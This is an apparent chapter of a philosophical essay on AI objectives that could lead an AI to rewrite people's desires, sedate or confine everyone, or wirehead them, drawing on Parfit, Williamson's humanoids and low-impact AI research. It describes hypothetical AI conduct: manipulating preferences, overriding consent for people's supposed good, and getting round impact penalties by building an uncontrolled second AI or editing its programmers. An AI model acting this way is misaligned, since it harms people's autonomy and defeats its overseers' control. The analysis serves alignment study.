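Philosophers came across this problem long before anyone raised it about AI. In "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best", an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) offers to improve his reader's life with an addictive drug. The reader would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and would always have plenty of the drug. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful unless it goes unsatisfied for an hour, and the injection doesn't feel like anything either. The reader would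 otherwise spend each day just as they do now.

Parfit uses the case against what he calls summative theories, on which a person's life goes better the more her satisfied desires outweigh her unsatisfied ones. You would mildly prefer not to become an addict and would always mildly regret it, but each morning you satisfy a much stronger desire. If your wish to be free of the drug has a strength of 100 in total, and each morning's craving has a strength of 10, your satisfied desires outweigh your unsatisfied one after the eleventh injection. Parfit thinks it absurd to call this a benefit, and most readers will agree.

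Parfit shows why we can't exclude desires that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in agony has an intense desire for the pain to stop, and would certainly prefer not to have that desire. Excluding it would imply that the pain isn't bad for her.

Parfit suggests counting only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You would globally prefer not to be an addict, both before the injections start and afterwards, so the drug makes your life worse however many cravings you satisfy. This would stop an AI that only gave people cravings, but not one that also changed their opinion of their lives. Parfit counts the preferences a person would have in each of the lives open to her, and if she would be glad of whichever life she got, he gives more weight to the stronger preference. So the AI could make the woman on the ground gladder to be there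 than she would ever have been to finish her novel.

Parfit also discusses a man, imagined by John Rawls, who could do important work in applied mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. If what is best for people depends only on their preferences, counting grass could be best for him. Preferences like his would be close to ideal for an AI designing people to be easy to satisfy.

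Parfit describes an alternative, an objective list theory, on which some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. His examples of bad things include being manipulated or deceived, and losing one's liberty or dignity. An AI that followed such a list would have a strong reason not to rewrite anyone's desires. But it would no longer simply give people what they want, and somebody would have to decide what goes on the list.

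### Does a satisfied desire add anything?

The drug improves the total because each new craving, once satisfied, counts in its favour. Fehige (1998) rejects this way of counting in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*. On his view, which he calls antifrustrationism, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. The satisfied cravings therefore add nothing, while your unsatisfied wish to be free of the drug counts against it, so making you an addict harms you. An AI that followed this view would have no reason to fill a galaxy with minds that want only what they already have.

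But the AI would have a reason to remove desires. *Trivially Satisfied Desires* (Hemmerich 2023) describes Beth, who is in prison and strongly desires to be free. She could probably escape through a tunnel, but a fellow inmate offers her a pill that is certain to remove her desire for freedom permanently. Fehige's antifrustrationism seems to recommend the pill, since it gets rid of her unsatisfied desire with no risk of failure. In the ten-period example, leaving the woman's desires alone produces a total shortfall of 4 (0.4 in each period), while rewriting them produces a shortfall of 1. Antifrustrationism therefore favours rewriting, and the AI would not need to give her any new desires.

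Hemmerich compares antifrustrationism with three other ways of measuring how well a person's desires are satisfied. Totalism adds up the strength of the satisfied desires. Proportionalism divides that sum by the strength of all the person's desires, and differentialism subtracts the strength of the unsatisfied desires from that sum. Suppose a woman's desires have a total strength of 10, and the satisfied ones account for 6 of it. An AI could satisfy the rest, delete them, or give her a new desire of strength 100 for something that is already true.

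| What the AI does | Totalism | Proportionalism | Differentialism | Antifrustrationism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0.6 | 2 | −4 |
| Satisfies every desire | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Deletes the unsatisfied desires | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Adds a desire that is already satisfied | 106 | 0.96 | 102 | −4 |

Under proportionalism and antifrustrationism, deleting desires is as good as satisfying them, and would usually be easier. Hemmerich gives the example of Anna, whose depression has left her with only one desire, to stay in bed all day. Both views imply that she is as well off as anyone can be. Totalism and differentialism avoid this, but under either view the AI does best by creating desires that are automatically satisfied. For example, it could make everyone intensely desire that one and one equal two. This would be about as pointless as the warehouse but less gruesome, because people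 could otherwise carry on with their lives.

Hemmerich argues that people already have such desires, odd as they may sound. When a school friend told him about Euler's identity, an equation linking several basic mathematical constants, he found it so beautiful that he wanted it to be true. He still wanted this after learning that mathematicians had proved it. An AI that could edit desires would only have to strengthen a kind that people already have, not invent a new one.

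### Adaptive preferences

People sometimes rewrite their own desires without any help. The political theorist Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach aren't worth having. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who live with lasting deprivation often learn to want only what seems within reach, so a measure based on their desires makes their situation look better than it is. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument about women who grow up expecting very little. Philosophers call such desires adaptive preferences, and Beth's pill would produce one instantly.

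Elster distinguishes adaptation that happens without a person's awareness from the deliberate shaping of one's own character, as when someone trains herself to want less. This distinction is grounds for condemning an AI that edits desires in secret, but it gives much weaker grounds for objecting to one that persuades people to want less, since they would be choosing the change themselves.

Sen's response is to look at what people are able to do and be instead of how satisfied they are. An AI that followed this standard would not lock anyone up. But it could leave every door open, keep the schools and theatres running, and make sure that nobody ever wanted to use them. It is doubtful that those people would still have the freedom Sen cares about, but a measure that only counted their options would show no loss.

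Nussbaum goes further and lists the capabilities that everyone should have. One is practical reason, the ability to form an idea of a good life and reflect critically on it. An AI that had to protect this ability couldn't reduce people to a single fixed desire. Her approach is the most promising of the three for this purpose, but like an objective list, it treats some things as important for people even if they have stopped wanting them.

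### Legitimate and illegitimate change

A designer could forbid the AI to change anybody's desires. That would rule out the rewiring, but also a great deal of ordinary help. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a woman called Mary who desires cake and wishes she didn't, and the ban would stop the AI from helping her. People's desires also change through teaching and friendship, as when pupils learn to love subjects they once found dull or friends pick up each other's tastes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences when they interact with others, or with an AI, rather than merely revealing them. If so, even an AI that tries only to find out what someone wants will have some effect on what they want.

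So the AI has to tell good influence from bad, and Carroll and colleagues argue that the scores alone won't enable it to. They set beside Bob a second example, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want it to. Once she has exercised she feels energetic, and wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired, even though she knows she won't want it then. Every number in this example is the same as in Bob's. Yet many people think that the AI should nudge Diana and should leave Bob alone, and no objective that depends only on the numbers can do both. (Some people would leave Diana alone too, on the grounds that she is entitled to her evening on the couch.)

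The difference must therefore lie in something the model leaves out. It might be whether the person agrees to the change beforehand. Mary does, but most schoolchildren don't, and a sufficiently persuasive AI could get anyone's agreement. It might instead be whether the person approves afterwards, but an AI that can rewrite desires can guarantee approval. Requiring both agreement and approval would rule out Parfit's drug, along with Diana's nudge and much of primary education.

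Recent work pays more attention to how people's desires change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers which judgements an AI should follow when people's moral judgements drift over time. The AI should perhaps ignore later answers if people have stopped considering all the information in front of them, but those answers are the better guide if people are still working out what they think. Either could produce the same drift, so the AI has to understand what is causing it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that an assistant that holds users to their past preferences will fit them less and less well as the world changes. It cites a 2026 argument by Kanwal and Tran that alignment should be about "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences". This describes the task better than satisfying whatever desires people happen to have, but it still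 requires a standard for deciding which influences to allow.

The reasons for changing someone's desires may matter as well. A good music teacher changes what her pupils want, but she doesn't choose which music to teach them to love by how easily she can supply it. An AI that maximises satisfied desires would choose people's new desires by how easily it could satisfy them. Designers could try to remove this motive by giving the AI no credit for satisfaction that depends on desires it has changed. The AI would then have no reason to change people's desires, but it would also have no reason to teach them anything unless teaching served desires they already had.

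Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose desires count. But people have little power to change each other's desires directly. Someone whose friend is unhappy in her marriage can listen, give advice or offer her a spare room, but can't simply make her stop minding.

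## How preventing harm leads to suspending or confining people

An AI designed to minimise suffering, danger or its own side effects can have a reason to put people to sleep, or at least to keep them indoors. A sleeping person feels no pain, runs few risks and changes almost nothing in the world. An AI that only has to prevent harm looks like a more modest design than one that maximises happiness or satisfies desires, because its designers don't need a theory of the good life, and people agree far more about what hurts them than about what makes life worth living.

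### Minimising suffering

Negative utilitarianism gives priority to reducing suffering, and in its strict form nothing else counts. Philosophers usually trace it to Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). In 1958, R. N. Smart published an objection in the journal *Mind* that critics still raise. In it, a ruler controls a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Using the weapon would end all human suffering, so a strict negative utilitarian has to call using it a duty.

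If an AI with this objective were forbidden to kill, it would still keep people in vaults in a dreamless sleep, where nobody suffers. It would also prevent births, since preventing a conception kills nobody. If its rule allowed it to let people die of old age, the last sleeper would die within about a century, and the AI would have reached Smart's outcome without breaking the rule.

Under strict negative utilitarianism, a very capable AI would choose to sedate people rather than cure every source of pain and leave them awake, though the second option may seem kinder. Both outcomes score zero if nobody suffers, but people who are awake might still stub a toe. Even a tiny chance of that makes sedation the better choice, because the objective gives no value to the good parts of being awake.

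Some negative utilitarians reply to Smart that anyone who tried to destroy humanity would probably fail and cause horrific suffering in the attempt. That is a good reason for a human not to try, but it doesn't apply to an AI powerful enough to succeed. The philosopher Simon Knutsson has argued that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it would require killing everyone if happier beings could take their place. He seems to be right, as the case of hedonium suggests, but this doesn't make either objective safer to give to an AI.

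A better answer draws on Popper's own text, which lists the relief of suffering alongside toleration and resistance to tyranny. A government that observed all three principles wouldn't sedate its citizens. Weaker versions of the view also make sedation harder to justify, because they give happiness some weight. Suppose an ordinary life contains 10 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, and a unit of suffering weighs w times as much as a unit of happiness. The life scores 10 − 2w and sedation scores 0, so the AI leaves people awake if w is below 5. If it can reduce the suffering in a life to 0.1, it leaves them awake for any w below 100. On these views, a more capable AI has less reason to sedate anyone. This doesn't hold if no amount of happiness can make up for the worst agony, because waking life always carries some risk of it.

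A negative utilitarian could also adopt Fehige's antifrustrationism. Most people want to stay alive and conscious, so killing or sedating them would frustrate some of their strongest desires. This deals well with the case of Smart's ruler, but a powerful AI could first give everyone something like Beth's pill.

### Protecting people from risk

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", from Astounding Science Fiction (1947), is the classic story about machines that protect people too well. Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town. A competitor opens nearby with a staff of small black robots, the humanoids, whose motto, which they call their Prime Directive, is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". When Underhill, upset about his failing business, drives into cross traffic, a humanoid stops him but doesn't try to punish him. It explains that driving is "much too dangerous"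 for humans, that every car will soon have a humanoid driver, and that the town won't need police once humanoids supervise everyone completely.

*Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006) recounts that the humanoids also won't let Underhill's wife cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces. She can't read novels either, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. Kirkus Reviews' review of *The Humanoids*, which covers both the story and the novel that followed it, adds that the humanoids forbid anything new, which makes sense because nobody knows how risky an untried activity is. When people find the protection frustrating, the humanoids operate on their brains to remove the impulse to rebel. They do this to their own inventor, who built them to help humanity after a war destroyed his planet. He comes back from surgery happy, with no memory of his former life.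 Underhill ends up sitting with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

Williamson later traced the story's mood to his infancy on a remote Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib for too long. He felt overprotected by people he loved and so couldn't hate.

We can check a story's logic even though the story isn't evidence about real machines. Suppose an activity injures someone with probability p, the injury does h units of harm, and the activity is worth v units to the person who does it. An AI that gives liberty a weight of λ will ban the activity when ph is greater than λv. An evening's cooking might carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury that does 50 units of harm, which is an expected harm of 0.005, and might be worth 1 unit to the cook. The AI will allow it if λ is above 0.005. If λ is zero, the AI will ban every activity that carries any risk,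 and almost every activity does. After banning driving, it would have no reason to allow less dangerous activities such as cooking.

So an AI with even a slight regard for liberty would let her keep cooking, provided that it measures v properly. If v is how much a person minds losing the activity, the humanoids' surgery reduces v to zero, and the ban no longer counts as a loss. The humanoids also treat her frustration as a harm, and the surgery removes that too.

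Obedience doesn't restrain the humanoids either. Their motto puts serving and obeying first, but Stoddard observes that the duty to protect overrides both and lets them take away all meaningful freedom of choice. Under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, and it must obey human orders unless they conflict with that duty. Stoddard thinks these laws amount to the same thing as the humanoids' motto, although Asimov's robots are ideal servants. Even so, in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", machines that plan the world economy make small errors that weaken the executives who oppose them, because humanity is better off with the machines in control. TV Tropes' page on Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* describes a more drastic case, in which an AI that follows the Three Laws gains the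 power to manipulate matter at will and puts humanity into a simulated paradise so that nobody can come to harm.

Designers can't just drop the duty to protect, because a good carer sometimes has to refuse. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) considers what could justify a machine in denying a person what she seems to want. One possibility is that her future self will be grateful, as a grown-up child is grateful to the parent who kept her from putting metal into an electrical socket. The humanoids could offer the same justification, since their inventor is grateful after his surgery. They would find it harder to meet Christian's other requirement. He argues that true care must empower people to care for each other and, where possible, to stop needing care. An AI that met this standard would, in effect, still value people's liberty after surgery had removed their desire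 for it. It would count it as a failure if a woman could no longer cook for herself, even if she had never burned her hand and no longer wanted to cook.

### Caution and the frozen world

If nobody can list every harm in advance, designers could tell an AI to do its task and otherwise change as little as possible. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI told to paint all cars pink. A low-impact AI should not use tiny machines that keep replicating after the last car is pink. The hope is that "have few side effects" is a simpler idea than "have no bad side effects", which requires a full account of what is bad.

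*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) defines the AI's objective as U = u − μR, where u is the score for the task, R is a penalty for impact, and μ is the penalty's weight. The paper caps u but not R, so that success at the task can't outweigh an enormous impact. R is roughly the distance between the world after the AI acts and the world if it had done nothing.

The behaviour this produces depends on how the designers measure the distance. The simplest measure is how far the world has moved from the state in which the AI found it. But people also add to that distance, for example by having children and building houses, and the AI can reduce it by making them stop. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, calls this the interference problem and rejects the measure because of it.

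Comparing the result with a world in which the AI does nothing can still favour confining people, even though people in that world carry on living. One measure that Arbital considers adds up how far each atom ends up from what its average position would have been had the AI done nothing. If a woman left alone would be equally likely to drive 100 kilometres east or west from home, her average position is her front door. Leaving her alone puts her 100 kilometres from that position, while keeping her at the door puts her exactly there, so confining her scores better than doing nothing. The same applies to anything whose movements are uncertain, so the penalty is lowest when everything stays at its average position. Arbital warns that a naive impact measure might have its minimum in a "weird, undesirable place", and gives the example of freezing all matter in the universe into stasis.

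Arbital also describes less drastic failures. An AI that had to cure cancer with minimal impact might kill enough people to keep the annual number of deaths the same as it would have been otherwise. It might also edit its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had never acted.

Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities instead of average positions. Their baseline is a world in which the AI never switches on. To make that a real possibility, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They then choose millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. If the facts include the woman's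 whereabouts, leaving her alone has no impact, but confining her has a large one because the chance that she is in the east falls from a half to zero.

Another proposed measure of an AI's impact is how hard its activity would be to detect. If an ideal observer fifty years from now would have to examine most of the evidence in the world to tell whether the AI had ever been on, the AI can't have changed much. If it had put everyone to sleep, the observer could tell almost immediately.

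These measures would penalise an AI for suspending people, but they could fail against a very powerful one. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that such an AI could take control of the world and set their chosen facts to whatever values it liked. They rely on the penalty to stop it from taking control in the first place.

Designers also have to let the AI do something useful. They could start with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI acts. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million steps might make no difference and the next one might go past the safe range. They propose several ways to allow a particular impact. In one, two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid on course for the Earth, and each works out one coordinate while considering only worlds in which the other AI is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI counts its own impact as low, but together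 they save the planet. This method fails if either AI can detect that the other is on.

### Attainable utility preservation

A later proposal measures impact by what the AI is able to achieve, so it gives the AI no reason to hold the world still. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published it in 2020 under the name attainable utility preservation. The designers choose a set of extra goals, which the AI uses only to measure its impact. For each goal i, the AI works out Q_i(s, a), the best total score it could expect on that goal if it took action a in state s. It compares this with Q_i(s, ∅), the best it could expect if it did nothing at that step. As Naiff and Goel present it, the penalty is

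Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ |Q_i(s, ∅)|

Suppose there are two extra goals, and the AI could score 10 on each after doing nothing. An action that changes these scores to 4 and 13 has a penalty of (6 + 3)/20, or 0.45.

Freezing all matter scores badly on this measure. If the AI also froze itself, it could no longer achieve anything, and its penalty would be 1. If it stayed in control of a frozen universe, its abilities would have grown enormously, and the formula penalises gains as well as losses. The AI also has no reason to undo the good it has already done, for example by making a cured cancer patient ill again, because it compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

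However, the formula measures the AI's abilities, not people's. The AI's penalty might hardly change if it suspended people whose activities neither help nor hinder its extra goals. Gaining the power to suspend everybody would probably incur a large penalty, but Naiff and Goel describe a loophole that Armstrong found. The AI could build a second AI outside its control, which could then gain the power that the first would be penalized for gaining. Persuading a human to do its bidding might also work. Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline, since a self-driving car that does nothing on a bend will crash.

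Other problems affect impact penalties in general. Weather is chaotic, so a sufficiently intelligent AI might realise that everything it does rearranges the atmosphere. If every action therefore gets the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer affects what the AI chooses. Two AIs can also each count as harmless because, if either stopped, the other would do the same job. In 2023, Naiff and Goel found little work on what happens to a measure of impact when the AI's model of the world changes, or on how to stop the AI from altering its model to make its impact look small.

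One proposed fix for low-impact AI is to train it on human judgements of impact, because people agree more about what counts as a big change than about what counts as a good one. Gandhi and Hitler, for example, would have disagreed about whether invading Poland was good, but both would have called it a big change. An AI that learned from these judgements would surely learn that putting everyone to sleep is an even bigger one. This seems the most promising fix, but it loses some of the simplicity that made low impact attractive, since the AI has to learn which changes people care about.

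### The argument for temporary suspension

Temporary suspension is harder to reject than permanent sedation or a frozen universe, because an AI could choose it even if its objective gave full weight to everything good in a life.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's life has a value of 80 and an irreversible mistake subtracts 100. If the AI acts now, it has a 10% chance of making such a mistake, so the expected value is 80 − 10 = 70. It could instead put everyone into a safe, dreamless sleep while it learns more, then wake them and act with only a 1% risk, for an expected value of 80 − 1 = 79. Unless suspension itself reduces the value by more than 9, the AI should suspend everyone.

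If learning reduces the risk of a mistake from p to q, and a mistake causes a loss of L, the AI will suspend people when the loss from suspension is less than (p − q)L. If a mistake causes a loss of 1,000, this limit rises to 90, which is more than the value of the whole life.

A suspension meant to be temporary could also last indefinitely. Suppose each year of study halves the risk of a mistake, from 10% to 5%, then to 2.5%, and so on. If a mistake would do 100 units of harm, the first year of study reduces expected harm by 5 units, the second by 2.5, the third by 1.25 and the fourth by about 0.6. If the AI counts a year asleep as 1 unit of harm, it should wake everyone after three years. If it counts a year asleep as harmless, it never wakes them, because another year of study always reduces expected harm.

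But if the danger comes from the AI's own mistakes, it could wait and study without suspending anyone. It would probably learn more that way, since people who are awake can tell it what they want. The argument for suspension therefore depends on the further premise that people who stay awake are in danger from something else. This is plausible, because they would still have accidents and fall ill, and might start a war. Even so, the AI would have to show that these dangers were worse than the harm of suspending them.

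The most obvious harm from suspension is lost time. If the sleepers age, ten years of suspension takes ten years from their lives. But a powerful AI might be able to stop them ageing, so that they wake with as many years ahead of them as before. Since everyone sleeps at once, nobody would miss a child growing up. Suspension also interrupts people's projects. A farmer might wake to find that her crops had died, though a more capable AI could reduce this harm too by looking after the farm for her. A careful enough AI might bring the total harm from lost time and interrupted projects below 9.

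Greater skill doesn't make up for a lack of consent. A surgeon who kept a patient under anaesthetic for an extra week to read up on her condition would wrong her even if she woke in perfect health. Doctors treat unconscious people without consent in emergencies only because they can't ask them. The AI could ask people before it put them to sleep, and would have a reason to if it were unsure how much they would mind. If it thinks suspension has an 80% chance of doing 2 units of harm and a 20% chance of doing 50, the expected harm is 11.6. That is enough to stop the AI from suspending people in the original example, but not when a mistake does 1,000 units of harm.

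If an AI treats lack of consent as one harm to weigh against others, large enough stakes will outweigh it. Designers who think that suspending people against their will is wrong whatever the stakes would have to forbid it outright. The AI then couldn't suspend anyone who refused, even for an hour to protect them from a disaster that only the AI could see coming.

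## Whether a life of engineered bliss would be a mistake

If pleasure is the only thing that is good for people, an AI that wireheads everyone has done what a friendly AI should do. Its objective would match the intended value, and the people who recoil from the result would be mistaken. Some participants in the debate about friendly AI hold this view. They also fairly complain that opponents of wireheading often say only that nobody wants it, as if that settled the matter.

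### The case for bliss

People usually contrast pleasure with other things they like, such as exploring the world and creating things for others to explore. Defenders of wireheading claim that people value both activities because the mental process is enjoyable. An AI that could rewire brains could produce the same enjoyment directly, including the thrill of discovery, without anyone discovering anything. It could also give that thrill to far more minds with the same resources.

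On this view, people's reluctance to accept engineered bliss is a habit left over from a harder world. Throughout history, people had to master their surroundings to survive, and anyone who only enjoyed herself would soon have gone hungry. It therefore made sense to distrust pleasure that came without achievement. A friendly AI would grow the food, cure the diseases and keep everybody safe for as long as the universe lasts. People would have nothing left to master, and they could enjoy unearned pleasure without endangering themselves. The result would be a lot like the Christian heaven, which many people hope to reach.

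Suppose a biologist insists that she values discovery itself. She knows this because her brain produces a feeling of approval when she thinks about discovering something. Defenders of wireheading say she knows all her values this way, so the AI might as well just produce the feeling.

The argument is strongest in its account of people's reluctance. If people would shrink from the jars whether or not the jars were bad for them, their reluctance is weak evidence that the jars are bad. But the same reasoning weakens the evidence that pleasure is good. People presumably like pleasure because it steered their ancestors towards food and mates, and a friendly AI would make that steering unnecessary too. A hedonist can reply that pleasure is different because anyone who feels it can tell directly that it is good. That may be true, but it relies on a direct judgement of value, and opponents will say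 they can judge just as directly that discovery is good.

The step about the biologist is weaker. A householder learns the temperature from a thermometer, but that doesn't mean she wants a warm thermometer. Likewise, the biologist may learn what she values from a glow without valuing only the glow. A man slipping off a cliff wants his rescuer to pull him back, not to take a pill that feels like having saved him. (The cliff proves less than it seems to, since a hedonist also wants the man saved, for the sake of his future pleasure.)

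### Uniform bliss and gradients of bliss

Pearce thinks uniform pleasure is incompatible with intelligence and prefers what he calls gradients of bliss. Suppose a woman's feelings now range from −10 at a funeral to 10 at a wedding on a made-up scale. In uniform bliss, she would feel 100 at every moment. With gradients, she might range from 80 to 100, so her worst hour would feel far better than anyone's best hour does today. She would still feel better at weddings than at funerals, so she could still learn from mistakes, prefer some people's company to others', and finish her novel.

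Gradients avoid most of what people dislike about the jars, because her life could go on much as before. But an AI that maximised pleasure would move her to uniform bliss as soon as it could do her thinking for her, since feeling 100 at every moment gives more total pleasure than moving between 80 and 100. Anyone who would still choose gradients at that point values something besides the amount of pleasure. Even with gradients, a mother who felt 80 at her daughter's funeral would feel better than she ever had before the change, and many people would think she had lost part of her love.

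### Valuing and enjoying

A common reply to the case for bliss is that valuing something differs from enjoying it. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls a conversation with the futurist Gregory Stock, who expected pills to replace the joy of scientific discovery. When Yudkowsky said he wouldn't take them, Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take one. He also cares whether people reach a happy state through their own efforts, which is a fact about their history rather than their feelings.

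This shows that Yudkowsky wants things other than happiness. A hedonist can accept that and still say he would be better off with the pill, just as a smoker's desire for a cigarette doesn't make the cigarette good for him. To refute the hedonist, Yudkowsky would need the premise that what people value on reflection determines what is good for them, which the hedonist denies.

Some hedonists go further and claim that people want only pleasure. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to refuse pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a survey of this debate, replies that people often choose the option they expect to be less pleasant. Defenders of Silverstein's view then have to appeal to unconscious desires, for which they have no proof.

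In essays from 2008 and 2009 on what he calls fun theory, Yudkowsky asks what would make a future worth living in. He wants it to contain real challenges and new things to learn, and he doesn't want people to become minor characters in a world run by greater minds. This is a good answer to the claim that a friendly AI would leave people nothing to master, because the AI could deliberately leave them something. It won't persuade a hedonist, who will say that challenges matter only because people enjoy them.

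### Nozick's experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument against hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A user would float in a tank with electrodes on her brain, believing she was writing a great novel or making a friend. In his 1989 version, friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everyone, so nobody has to stay unplugged to look after other people. Users forget they ever plugged in. An offer from a friendly AI would be nearly the same.

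Nozick thought people would refuse to plug into the experience machine because they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them, and because they want to be a certain kind of person. The New Statesman (2025) explains that people value being kind or generous, not only the experience of it. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide".

A user of Nozick's experience machine wrongly believes that she is living a full life. Somebody in a bliss loop may have no false beliefs, in which case the objection to deception doesn't apply to her. Nozick's other reasons for refusing the machine do apply, since she does nothing and there is little to say about what kind of person she is.

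The argument can't refute hedonism by going straight from what people want to what is good for them. Most people want wealth, but it doesn't follow that everyone should. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers an inference to the best explanation, that so many people value reality for its own sake because it is good for them. This version doesn't beg the question, but it fails if something else explains equally well why people refuse a life of engineered bliss.

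### Why people refuse the machine

Several researchers have changed the details of the machine to find out why people refuse it. All the percentages below come from surveys about hypothetical choices.

| Version of the choice | Who answered | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 machine | 79 students | 16% |
| Already in the machine, reality not described | 24 students | 46% |
| Already in the machine, reality is a prison | 24 students | 87% |
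| Already in the machine, reality is a rich artist's life | 24 students | 50% |
| A stranger who has been much happier in the machine | about 80 students | 55% |
| A stranger who would be equally happy either way | 81 online workers | 10% |
| A machine for oneself, with much better experiences | 140 online workers | 42% |
| The same, when family and friends have all plugged in | 101 online workers | 68% |

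Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's own version on first-year marketing and philosophy students. Many of those who refused to plug in had not accepted the story as told. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused rejected one of its assumptions, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% said it would be depressing to come out every two years to choose their next experiences, as users do in the 1974 version. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople similarly failed to imagine the scenario as described.

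Felipe De Brigard ran the reversed versions in 2010, with undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to the door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks if you want him to unplug you. De Brigard told some students nothing about their real lives, others that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third group that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Half of this third group still preferred the machine. De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real. He still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

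Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, and there is good evidence for it elsewhere. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) cites an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random as a reward. Only about 10% swapped when given the chance, although about half would have done so if they had followed only their tastes.

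De Brigard's evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Each group had 24 students, and the results for the Monaco version and the version that left reality undescribed differ by one student. The only result the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports for the reversed case is that 13% chose reality, a figure from the prison version, where students had a strong reason to stay in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, adds that reversing the story makes status quo bias favour the machine rather than removing it.

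In the reversed story, the student also loses everyone they know. Basil Smith raised this problem in 2011, and it affects a story Weijers tells to make the same point as De Brigard. In Weijers's story, a philosopher at a conference takes a pill that returns him to reality, which is slightly dull. Nearly all his friends and family are either in experience machines themselves or don't exist in reality, and his real father isn't the man he knows as Dad. He may want to go back into the machine because of his family, even if he cares little about keeping things as they are.

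To avoid favouring either side, Weijers asked students about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. A small majority thought Boris should choose the machine. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of workshop slides, Weijers (2018) breaks down the rise of about 40 percentage points in support for the machine since Nozick's version. He attributes 16 points to removing irrelevant features of the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to giving Boris a history in both worlds. That history is meant to reduce status quo bias, and choosing for a stranger may reduce it too, but the bias would still explain at most 24 points of the rise.

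Nearly all of Boris's best experiences happened in the machine, which gives him another reason to choose it. Someone who values reality but values pleasure more would send him back to the machine. Rowland therefore used a scenario in which the two lives were equally happy. Of 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 73 chose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

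Hedonists have an answer to this result too. Rowland's survey did not offer "it makes no difference" as an option, although only one of the 73 respondents said they would have chosen it. A more serious objection is that choosing reality in this version means giving up no pleasure, so someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose it in case she is wrong. Philosophers call this the freebie problem. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, also reject the older argument, because a vast majority no longer refuses once distracting details are removed from the scenario, and the remaining refusals have other explanations.

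The last two rows of the table may be the most revealing comparison. In his 2018 surveys, Weijers offered people a machine of their own, in which they would meet improved versions of their friends but no real people. Acceptance rose by 26 points when he added that their real friends and families had already gone into machines. A good deal of what looks like love of reality is therefore attachment to particular people. Refusals could also become less common over time, since each person who plugs in gives her friends less reason to stay out. Most people might end up in machines even if an AI let them choose for themselves.

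Many people seem to give reality some weight, enough to decide between equally pleasant lives but often not enough to outweigh a much happier one. The surveys undermine the stronger claim that almost everyone rejects the machine and that only the value of reality can explain why.

However, the machines in these surveys all provided adventures, friendships and apparent achievements, so people's willingness to use one is weak evidence that they would accept a single blissful sensation forever. A 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested something a little closer to that. When they replaced the machine with a pill that changed how people felt but not what they perceived, the share who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. But people who take the pill still live their lives, so it is more like Pearce's gradients than a bliss loop. Even if most people wanted permanent bliss for themselves,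 that would not justify imposing it on everyone else.

### Before and after

Most people today would refuse a life of permanent bliss in a jar, but an AI could ensure that everyone living that way approved of it. Defenders of wireheading give weight to this later judgement. They ask how people can know they don't want permanent bliss if they have never tried it. Some add that people who object needn't worry, because the AI can change their preferences until they want it.

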